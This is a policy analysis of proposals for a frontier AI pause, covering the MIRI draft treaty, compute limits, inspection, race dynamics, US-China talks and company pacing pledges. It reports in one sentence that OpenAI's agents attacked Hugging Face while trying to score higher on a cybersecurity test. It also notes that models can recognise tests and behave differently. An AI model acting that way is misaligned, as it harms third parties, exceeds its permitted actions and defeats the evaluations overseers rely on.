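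But this is consistent with Downs and colleagues, who expect a deep agreement to need enforcement and cite the Pelly Amendment as an example of enforcement by a single state. They also discuss oil tankers, which for more than two decades discharged several times as much oil as the rules allowed. Compliance became almost perfect after states required tankers to carry special ballast tanks and gained the power to detain ships without them, which cost the owner about $20,000 a day. Inspectors in port can see whether a ship has these tanks, just as they can see whether it carries a driftnet.

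These four cases don't show how often non-binding pauses succeed, because this section includes only pauses that most states followed. A fair estimate would need a list of all such calls, including the forgotten ones. Some well-known calls would count as failures. Heyns's 2013 call for national moratoriums on autonomous weapons did not produce a general pause. The General Assembly has repeatedly called for a moratorium on executions since 2007, and votes in favor grew from 104 to 130 by 2024, but China, Iran, Saudi Arabia and the United States have continued to execute people.

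## Who could order a frontier AI pause, and on what conditions

Only the Security Council could order every state to pause frontier AI. It would have to treat the technology as a threat to the peace, and China and the United States, home to most of the leading developers, could each veto the order. These two governments could also impose much of a pause without the UN, by restricting their own companies and controlling which other countries get AI chips. A detailed draft treaty from 2025 proposes this approach. Its definition of what must stop is far more precise than Kaye's or Bachelet's, but it is almost as vague about when the pause could end.

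### Four proposals

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months and to write shared safety rules in the meantime. The letter said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading laboratory announced a pause and no government imposed one. The proposed pause had a clear start and minimum length, but its scope was less clear because OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size or the computing power used to train it.

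In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines during the General Assembly's annual gathering of leaders. They wanted governments to agree on international red lines, and a means of enforcing them, by the end of 2026. The organisers suggested examples, such as keeping AI away from nuclear launch decisions, but left the choice to governments. A year later Türk was still asking states to agree on red lines. The UN's own talks on AI are not due to produce even "common understandings" before 2027, so governments will almost certainly miss the deadline.

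A month after the red lines call, the Future of Life Institute organised the Statement on Superintelligence, which tens of thousands of people signed. Superintelligence means AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The signatories called for a prohibition on developing it until there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". This is a conditional moratorium, because the prohibition would end once those conditions were met.

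The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, drafted a full treaty of 15 articles with commentary, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They believe developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe before somebody builds it. They acknowledge that experts disagree, but argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt lasting decades if necessary.

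| Proposal | What would stop | What starts the pause | What ends it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Laboratories stop immediately | At least six months pass | Laboratories, or governments if they fail to act |
| Red lines call, September 2025 | Uses and behaviours that governments choose | An agreement by the end of 2026 | Nothing, since red lines are permanent | Governments |
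| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Not specified | Scientific consensus and public support | Not specified |
| MIRI draft treaty, November 2025 | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | The treaty enters into force | Not specified in the treaty text | The United States and China, by consensus |

A company could comply with the October 2025 statement while training ever larger models, as long as none of them was superintelligent. The MIRI draft would stop the company much earlier, because nobody knows how close a given model is to superintelligence.

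### What the UN's AI bodies may do

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI, neither of which can order or recommend a pause. Its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two may have the same nationality or affiliation, and none may work for the UN. They mainly produce a yearly summary of existing research, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Panel could report that most researchers consider a certain kind of training dangerous, but telling governments to stop it would exceed its terms.

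The same resolution set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of up to two days for governments, companies and other groups. Participants discuss cooperation and share good practice, and the two co-chairs write a summary. The co-chairs of the 2027 meeting in New York must also consult governments and seek "common understandings" on priorities. These would feed into a review of the UN's digital policy but would still be soft law. At that review, the Assembly may decide whether to keep the Panel and the Dialogue.

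Both bodies deal only with non-military AI, which would be a serious limit if they ever negotiated a pause. A government could move a prohibited training run into a military data centre if the pause did not cover those sites.

The Assembly set up the Panel and the Dialogue by consensus, according to Spain's Foreign Ministry's *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025). That consensus broke in February 2026, when the United States demanded a vote on the Panel's members. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions and only the United States and Paraguay against. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* quotes the American delegate, who called both bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian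 aid. The European Union welcomed the Panel, while China asked it to treat helping countries build their own AI capacity as a core issue.

A much closer vote followed in the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions. Russia had introduced a draft resolution affirming the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI in development. According to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which summarises the UN's press release of 25 November, the committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. Kommersant gives 42 abstentions, lists Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea as co-sponsors, and says the full Assembly will consider the draft in December.

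The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence the digital policy review before governments had discussed the substance. Britain said the vote showed there was no consensus, and Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, said their objections were mainly procedural. Russia denied that the draft duplicated existing work. China, India and Brazil voted in favour, according to the Moscow radio station Govorit Moskva.

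The 57 votes against were not a rejection of every UN role in AI. The EU had supported the Panel nine months earlier, and its complaint in November was about timing and process. Some governments may have been reluctant to support a text from Russia and North Korea. Zambia said it abstained because nobody had secured money for poorer countries to take part in the next Dialogue. But the committee was voting only on who should host discussions, a much smaller matter than a pause, and the two countries that matter most for frontier AI still took opposite sides.

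American objections extend to military AI. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States voted against a resolution on the subject after supporting a similar one in 2024. The United States said the text risked leading to a "global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology. MIRI's treaty would create such a regime, although the United States and China would be in charge of it.

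### A treaty led by two governments

The MIRI draft gives the most important decisions to an Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China. They decide by consensus, so either can block a decision. A technical body coordinates inspections, approves transfers of chips and proposes changes to the limits. In an emergency, its director-general can change a limit at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

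Other states could join and recommend amendments but would have no vote. An amendment takes effect as soon as the Council agrees, so two governments could rewrite a binding text for everyone who had joined, whereas nearly 200 governments can vote on UN texts that bind nobody. Scher and colleagues say this design reflects where AI power lies and keeps the treaty flexible, and they expect the Council to grow. A government such as India's or France's might reasonably refuse to join on these terms.

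Two states can conclude such a treaty without the UN, but it would not bind other states, so the draft gives them a reason to join. Members could normally buy AI chips from one another, but sales to non-members would normally be refused. Members would also need permission to sell other advanced chips to non-members.

The threat is credible because so few companies make the chips. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine that advanced chip factories need. China is building its own supply chain, which is one reason the plan needs China as a member. Cutting off chips would resemble the American threat to fish imports in 1991, except that the United States had no need for driftnets, while under this treaty it and China would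 have to give up the activity they were trying to stop elsewhere.

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause alone would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by the United States and China, without enforcement against others, might gain a couple of years before another developer caught up. So a treaty between two governments could delay frontier AI but not stop it for decades.

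Taiwan would be essential to the agreement but could hardly sign it, since China does not recognise it as a state. The draft's solution is modelled on how Taiwan's nuclear sites are inspected. Taiwan does not belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, examine its facilities under a separate arrangement with the agency and the United States.

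The draft's weakest legal claim is that members may use force. A member may take "Protective Actions", ranging from cyber sabotage to air strikes on data centres, if there is credible evidence that anyone, including a non-member, is trying to build superintelligence. Except in emergencies, the member must first try other means, such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council, and its action must be proportionate. The Executive Council reviews the action only afterwards.

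Scher and colleagues base the use of force to enforce a pause on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article refers to an armed attack, and training a model is not one. Members of the pause agreement could promise not to retaliate against each other, but they could not sign away a non-member's right under the Charter to be free from attack. The Charter also takes precedence over conflicting treaties. A lawful strike on a non-member's data centre would therefore probably need the Security Council's authorisation. To get it, the United States and China would have to persuade at least seven other Council members and avoid a veto by Britain, France or Russia. The UN therefore matters much more for enforcing such a pause than for starting one.

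A state could legally leave the agreement, but it would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Scher and colleagues admit that they found little precedent for such a condition. The United States and China would also be unlikely to honour it, since a state that leaves to race ahead would want to keep its chips.

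### A limit on computing power

A minister who could not tell which systems Bachelet's call covered would find the MIRI draft's main limits easier to apply. Training a model consists of an enormous number of simple calculations, known as floating-point operations, and the draft limits their total. Engineers commonly estimate this total, *C*, as

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of the model's parameters (the values that training adjusts) and *D* is the number of word fragments it learns from. A university that wants to train a model with 7 billion parameters on 1 trillion word fragments will need about 4.2 × 10²² operations.

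The draft prohibits training with more than 10²⁴ operations and requires permission above 10²². The university would have to report its code, data and estimate beforehand. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve the run in writing at the data centre, and the university could use only methods on an approved list. The hardware affects how long it takes to reach each limit. The unit here is Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, and the times assume that the chips run at half their top speed in a low-precision format:

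| Operations | Rule in the draft | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No permission needed | Up to 7.3 days | Up to about 100 seconds |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Permission and monitoring | 7.3 days to 2 years | 100 seconds to 2.8 hours |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited | More than 2 years | More than 2.8 hours |

The draft lets people keep up to sixteen of these chips without monitoring, because a cluster that size would need two years to reach the prohibited level. Sixteen chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Anyone with a larger cluster would have to keep it in a declared facility.

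The minister would therefore know which training runs are covered, who approves them, and that an unapproved run does not start. The draft sets no deadline for the inspectors, so either government could block another country's research indefinitely by not signing. In the surveillance example, a similar default was the part of a precise clause most likely to lose support.

The limit is set by the number of operations, which is not what makes a model dangerous. Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before a model is trained, so they use computing power, which can be measured in advance.

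The compute threshold also goes out of date quickly. In the cited research, better methods cut the operations needed for a given capability to a third each year. A capability that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²⁴ ÷ 3ⁿ after *n* years, falling to 10²², the level that needs no permission, after about 4.2 years. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equal to nearly two years' progress at the average rate.

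This is why the draft also prohibits research that would make training much more efficient. That prohibition is far less precise, because officials would have to decide whether a new training method "materially" advances superintelligence or merely improves a medical application, which is allowed. A limit on computing power therefore stays useful only if someone also makes difficult scientific judgements, even though the limit itself looks easy to check.

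Scher and colleagues set the limit low to leave a margin. Several models near the state of the art in 2025, including DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, exceeded it by a factor of three to five. The treaty would not remove such models, many of which are already public, but it would limit further training of them to 10²³ operations. However, a limit on training does not stop models from becoming more capable by using more computing power when they answer, as OpenAI's o-series began to do in 2024.

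### A capability test

A capability test would trigger a pause when a model could do something specific, such as guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon or carry out AI research without help. It measures the danger more directly than a count of computing operations does, and a very large but harmless model would not trigger a pause.

The main difficulty is that a developer has to train a model before anyone can test it. If the model proves dangerous, the pause begins when the company already has it and somebody could steal it. Testing at intervals during training reduces this problem but does not remove it.

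Passing a safety test is also weaker evidence than failing one. A model that designs a dangerous virus has shown that it can, but a model that doesn't may have been asked in the wrong way. Scher and colleagues point out that a new prompting technique could make an old model perform much better. Some models can also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. A minister who wanted a test would have to choose the tasks and the pass mark, decide how hard testers must try, and repeat the tests as techniques improved.

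In addition to setting limits, the MIRI draft lets the technical body test permitted models to see whether the limits need lowering. The body can also pause a training run if monitoring reveals "worrisome" capabilities or behaviour. The draft does not define "worrisome", which is no more exact than "high risk" in Bachelet's report, but unlike the report, it names who decides.

### Scientific consensus

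The October 2025 statement's condition for lifting the pause concerns safety itself, so it would not go out of date as training methods improved. The minister would still have to ask which scientists count, how many must agree, and who announces their agreement.

Surveys can measure researchers' opinions, but someone still has to decide how much agreement counts as broad consensus. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of the AI researchers who responded saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. If that share fell to 5%, a company might claim broad consensus that superintelligence is safe. A critic could answer that one researcher in 20 still saw a serious chance of catastrophe, and that many of the others worked for companies that wanted to build superintelligence.

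The UN's Scientific Panel could describe how far researchers agree, and its members must disclose conflicts of interest. But its report cannot prescribe policy, so governments would have to decide for themselves whether the level of agreement met the condition. The United States rejects the Panel in its current form. "Strong public buy-in" is even harder to establish, because the statement does not specify which public, and majorities in different countries may disagree about whether they want superintelligence.

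Under this condition, the prohibition stays in place by default while scientists disagree. This suits people who fear superintelligence but gives supporters of superintelligence little reason to accept the condition. Scientists might also agree and be wrong.

Ending MIRI's proposed pause raises the same difficulty. The treaty has unlimited duration and sets no condition for lifting the pause. In the commentary, Scher and colleagues suggest several, including years of success in solving alignment problems (making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend), an established consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. They say the details remain open to debate. They define the start of the pause by an exact number of computing operations but leave its end to the future judgement of the United States and China.

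An inexact condition for lifting a pause may be the best option available for now. Researchers can measure how much computing power a training run uses, but they have no accepted way to show that a system smarter than themselves is safe, so a more exact condition written today could turn out to be the wrong one.

### Verifying a limit on training

Frontier training requires thousands of specialised chips, which makes it easier to monitor than most software. The MIRI draft would therefore have governments locate existing chips, track each new one from the factory, and check what the chips in declared facilities were doing.

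Authorities would look for existing chips by combining mandatory reporting with sales records, electricity use and intelligence. Scher and colleagues consider data centres with 100,000 chips easy to find and those with 10,000 probably fairly easy. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and think that finding those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Larger data centres are easier to find largely because they use more electricity. An H100 can draw about 700 watts, so 100,000 need 70 megawatts before cooling, whereas 16 need about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a few electric ovens.

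Members would have 120 days to gather their larger clusters into declared facilities and register them. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. New chips would be easier to track because few factories make them.

Inspectors must then tell prohibited training from permitted inference (running a finished model to answer questions). Chips that train a large model together must constantly exchange results, so they need much faster connections than chips used for inference. Inspectors could therefore require slow cables between chips declared for inference. They could also measure power use, install tamper-proof cameras, or rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether it gives the same result.

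Several parts of this do not work reliably yet. Chips that securely report their own use would reduce the need for inspectors, but Scher and colleagues expect them to take another two to five years to develop. They base this on estimates from the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank. Until then, inspectors would need continuous physical access, or the chips would have to be switched off. Slow cables hinder training only while it needs fast ones, which is partly why the draft bans research into training across scattered sites.

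Inference, which the plan permits, could also become a problem. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not seem capable enough to contribute much to building superintelligence. If a model can do advanced AI research, inspectors have to know what it is working on as well as whether the chips are being used for training. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how difficult this would be, and that it could become impossible if models keep improving before a treaty takes effect. Models have become much more capable since then, so this is probably the most outdated part of the plan.

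Secret research would be harder to detect than secret data centres. The draft proposes interviews with researchers, checks on where they work, and protection and asylum for whistleblowers. The leading companies employed perhaps 5,000 technical staff in 2025, so tracking the most important of them may be feasible. But a small team with a new idea and ordinary computers could escape notice.

The United States and China could also each veto a surprise inspection on their own territory. The draft requires a country to open a suspected site within 24 hours, but only after the Executive Council has agreed by consensus to inspect it. This is weaker than the rule in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues took as a model. Under that convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the governing council vote to stop it, and the accused state has no say. The draft partly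 compensates by letting both powers run their own intelligence operations and giving them everything the technical body learns.

Those operations would run into the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe, because an inspector who can see that a data centre is not training a model may also see military or commercial secrets. The draft allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites and forbids inspectors to take data out of training facilities. Measuring electricity use from outside reveals less than examining code, so some level of inspection may satisfy both sides. Nobody has tested such inspections between rival governments at a working AI data centre.

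Inspectors would have far less to count with spyware, because it runs on ordinary servers and no small group of factories supplies an essential part. Facial recognition needs cameras, which are easy to see, but inspectors would have to examine the computers behind them to tell whether the pictures go to identification software. Limiting chips would not help with either technology, because both need far less computing power than frontier training.

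A frontier AI pause could depend on some of the powers that the UN's calls to pause surveillance technology were meant to restrain. The MIRI draft lets members check on one another using intelligence methods that include "cyber" and "signals" capabilities, and it would have governments monitor the employment of researchers who had broken no law. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could misuse such powers, but they see a greater danger in the concentration of power in whoever builds superintelligence. As protection, they propose narrow legal authority, transparency and control by several states. Kaye and Bachelet wanted safeguards of this kind in place before governments used the tools. The draft gives members 120 days to find their chips but sets no deadline for adopting the safeguards.

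## State rivalry and company interests in frontier AI

Governments that refuse to pause frontier AI mostly fear that a rival will overtake them, whereas those that refuse to pause facial recognition want to keep watching people in their own country, which they can do whatever other countries decide. Fear of a rival is a stronger reason to refuse, but it also makes a bargain possible, because each side would gain if the other stopped. In autumn 2026 the United States and China agreed to talk about the dangers of AI, on terms that required neither to slow down. The heads of several leading developers have gone further and now say they favour a slower pace, though their critics dispute how much slower it would be and who should set the rules.

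### What a government would give up

The value of frontier AI to a government depends largely on how it compares with what the government's rivals have, unlike the value of cameras aimed at a country's own residents. For example, a model that finds software flaws faster than any other is an advantage only until a rival has one as good.

A government that paused frontier AI training would give up an advantage it hopes to have later, but its agencies would keep the models they already use. A pause on the use of surveillance tools, by contrast, takes away something the police have today.

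In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). On this view, the danger comes from the rival, so more danger is a reason to develop AI faster. It becomes a reason to stop only if a government thinks its own systems could get out of control too.

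### The race in numbers

An example with invented figures shows how much depends on that belief. States A and B each choose to pause frontier AI or race. If both pause, each gets 3 points. If one races alone, it gets 5 points for its lead and the other gets none. If both race, each gets 1 point, because they spend heavily and end up roughly level.

With these payoffs, A should race whatever B does, because racing earns A 5 points rather than 3 if B pauses, and 1 rather than 0 if B races. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by pausing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to AI companies.

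Now suppose that each state would lose 20 points from an uncontrolled system, whoever built it. If one state races, the chance of such a system is 15%, so each state's expected loss is 3 points. If both race, each neglects safety to keep up, and the chance rises to 18% or, in a worse case, 25%.

| A's payoff when | No shared danger | 15% if one races, 18% if both do | 15% if one races, 25% if both do |
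|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A races, B pauses | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| A pauses, B races | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Both race | 1 | −2.6 | −4 |

At 15% and 18%, A no longer gains by breaking a joint pause, because racing alone is worth 2 points and pausing together is worth 3. But A still does slightly better by racing if B races, so each state does what it expects the other to do, and either a joint pause or a race can last. At 15% and 25%, A should pause even if B races, because the added danger of a second racer would outweigh what A gains by keeping up.

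In the middle case, A should pause if it thinks there is at least a 29% chance that B will. If the danger from a single racer is 11%, and a second racer still adds three percentage points, A needs to be 67% sure that B will pause. If the danger from a single racer is below 10%, A should not pause even if it is certain that B will. Inspections can make A more confident that B will pause, within the limits set by the trade-off between transparency and security. Evidence that the danger is real lowers the confidence A needs.

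Both states have to believe in the danger, though. If B sees no danger, it races for the reasons in the first column, and in the middle case A then races too. The example also treats the two states as equals, but a joint pause would favor whichever is ahead. It would keep the other state behind, and if that state therefore values a joint pause at only 1.5 points, it prefers to race even when the danger is 15%.

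### The fear of cheating

The most common argument against a pause is that countries or companies that cheated would overtake those that complied. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He says that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first.

Undetected cheating on a pause is a serious worry because the leads in frontier AI are short. Scher and colleagues estimated the American lead at about six months. If that is right, a state that cheated undetected for that long might well take the lead.

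How much cheating on a pause would matter depends on whether the states that complied could catch up. If people do most of the research, a state that discovers the cheating can resume work and close a gap of a few months. If AI models do most of it, each model helps build a better one, so the gap could widen every month and a late discovery might be useless. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) said in September that this process, known as recursive self-improvement, had begun across the industry. It makes a pause seem more urgent, but it also makes cheating more attractive.

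One reply to the worry about cheating on a pause is that a cheat who builds an uncontrollable system is harmed along with everyone else. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, applies this to China, arguing that the Communist Party's concern with control gives it little reason to tolerate autonomous systems it can't control. She also points to recent changes in Chinese practice. An analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026 found that only 3.6% came with a safety report. But Tencent has since published an 81-page account of its Hy4 model that includes outside tests for severe risks, and DeepSeek has commissioned an assessment of whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control. In September, a Chinese government policy document added loss of control to its list of risks.

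This is reasonable evidence that people in Chinese companies and ministries take the danger seriously, but weaker evidence that China would stop, since a company can test a finished model carefully and still train the next one as fast as it can. Thorbecke also notes that Chinese officials publicly dismiss existential threats as American fearmongering. Shared danger does not deter a government that trusts its own engineers to keep control, and most governments would probably justify cheating to themselves this way.

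*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) sets out a proposal from the AI Futures Project, the AI forecasting group where Lifland works. The group wants the United States to pause AI research before negotiating with China, both to buy time and to show that it is serious. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race, the group wants the United States to resume, but only as fast as it must to avoid losing.

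The AI Futures Project and Amodei disagree largely about how long it will take to make advanced AI safe. Amodei thinks an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk, while the AI Futures Project thinks many years are needed. If Amodei is right, slowing American development and tightly limiting chip exports to China might provide most of the necessary time. But if it takes many years, the American lead is far too short for those measures to do so, and an agreement with China is probably unavoidable.

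### What Washington and Beijing put in writing

Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the closely matching statements that each government published afterwards. Both governments said they would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November (the White House wrote "by November"), and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

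The United States and China could not agree on what to call the technology. The White House said that both sides would refer to AI as "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese text still called it AI, as did *Urgent* (2026), the announcement by the state news agency Xinhua. More seriously, Berkowitz reports that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, describes the Chinese statement as one page long with few details, and says the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

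Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, for about an hour. This time less of what they reportedly agreed was in writing:

| Date | Subject | Where it appeared | What it asks of the two states |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | AI dialogue | Both governments' written statements | To exchange views, next in November |
| September | Channel for AI incidents | Both governments' written statements | To set it up |
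| November | Preventing AI's security risks and keeping it "always under human control" | China's written account | To "strengthen communication and coordination" |
| November | "Joint guardrails" | Trump's remarks to reporters | Not specified |
| November | Human involvement in military decisions that use AI | Bessent's television interview | To launch no major military operation without a human |

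*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks included the military agreement. Neither government has explained how the agreement will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Thorbecke calls it "the lowest imaginable bar" for cooperation between the two. Her account does not make clear whether the promised November session of the dialogue took place.

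On the day he spoke of joint guardrails, Trump also told the summit that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). These positions are compatible if the guardrails are a private arrangement between the United States and China. Three days earlier, his Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The Chinese government could easily see a proposal to slow down, made alongside tighter chip controls, as an attempt to preserve an American lead.

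The record is consistent with two governments that worry about accidents but do not yet see enough danger to change course. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI threatens humanity, while Xi said that people must keep control of it. A channel for incidents is useful under either view and requires almost nothing of either side, which makes it a very shallow agreement in Downs and colleagues' terms.

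The AI channel could still lead to further cooperation. Some people have compared it to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. The two governments agreed to set up the hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and in August they and Britain signed the treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Fear from the crisis motivated both agreements, though the hotline did not produce the treaty. An AI channel might similarly matter most after a serious incident, by giving each government evidence that the danger is shared. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

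### More money and fewer companies

The sums at stake are far larger than in the surveillance trade. In November 2026, the chip designer Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, almost ten times the uncertain $12 billion estimate for the entire spyware industry. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic had made a profit in two consecutive quarters and put its total potential market at $30 trillion, roughly a quarter of the world's yearly output. Companies choose such figures to impress investors, but investors who believe even part of them have a reason to resist a long pause.

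Governments have a different stake in frontier AI companies than in NSO Group. Israel valued NSO partly because the Israeli government could offer its Pegasus spyware to foreign leaders. The United States is counting on its AI companies for growth, tax revenue and military strength, and a pause could also hurt savers who own their shares. An AI company therefore has less need of a sympathetic political leader, because a pause would hurt its home government too.

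A pause on frontier AI would be easier to enforce in one respect, because it would cover few companies. A pause on spyware would have to reach dozens of vendors, some with owners and programmers in different countries. Perhaps a dozen companies, almost all of them American or Chinese, train models near the frontier, and they depend on an even smaller group that makes advanced chips and the machines used to produce them. Spyware vendors have moved between countries when rules tightened, but this would be much harder for a company that needs tens of thousands of monitored chips and a power station's output of electricity.

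So two governments could stop most of the industry fairly quickly. For the same reason, a few executives have unusual influence over whether those governments decide to.

### Companies that ask for a slower pace

Several of those executives have begun to ask for restraint. The turning point was the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, which OpenAI's agents carried out while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the attack had forced the company to pause its own model training. He later said the industry might have to pace development so that society could prepare.

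By the end of July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies, including Amodei, had signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). Critics called the signatories naive about China and accused them of regulatory capture, or seeking rules that would protect their own position. Critics also asked why the industry needed Washington to stop work it could stop itself.

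The payoff example is a partial answer. A company that stops alone may lose customers, staff and investors to one that doesn't. Companies in one country can avoid this problem because their government can bind them all, but no authority can bind both the United States and China. The example explains only why a company would not stop for long by itself. A company could still refuse to train or release a particular model it thought dangerous.

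Amodei's September essay, which the High Commissioner welcomed in his open letter, turned the idea into a three-step plan. First, each company would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Some of this would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

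Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". He said he had seen little sense in the 2023 open letter's call for a six-month pause because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of that time. He thinks current models give them plenty to study. According to Karpf, Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) describes new commitments from the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and others.

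Voluntary commitments leave the timing and length of any slowdown to each company. Ten days before the essay appeared, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit for AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than case-by-case decisions.

### Six weeks and 14 days

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay and Anthropic would extend it if necessary. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

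The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although it thinks its model slightly understates the effect. The figure is low mainly because Anthropic's other research continues, so its staff can keep looking for better methods and use them when training starts.

Amodei also announced that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making later models more capable. For legislation, he suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days at first. The AI Futures Project expects waits of this kind to matter more, because they interrupt the process by which AI speeds up AI research. Its median estimates assume that the wait applies throughout the period of rapid progress:

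| Wait before a new model may help build the next | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are a forecasting group's projections, with wide ranges, and they assume the wait applies to every model improvement. They still suggest that the measure that sounds more impressive does less. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds both measures far too small. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, but now thinks slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison. If Anthropic needed six more generations of models to reach a dangerous level, the waits would total 84 days.

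Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares, newly listed that month, rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's trading proves little, but it does not support the idea that any restraint would scare shareholders away. Investors may also have concluded, as the AI Futures Project did, that the delay would change little.

Anthropic's earlier promises give critics another reason for doubt. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers cited Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The statement came 12 days before the training delay became public, so it was not a response to that delay.

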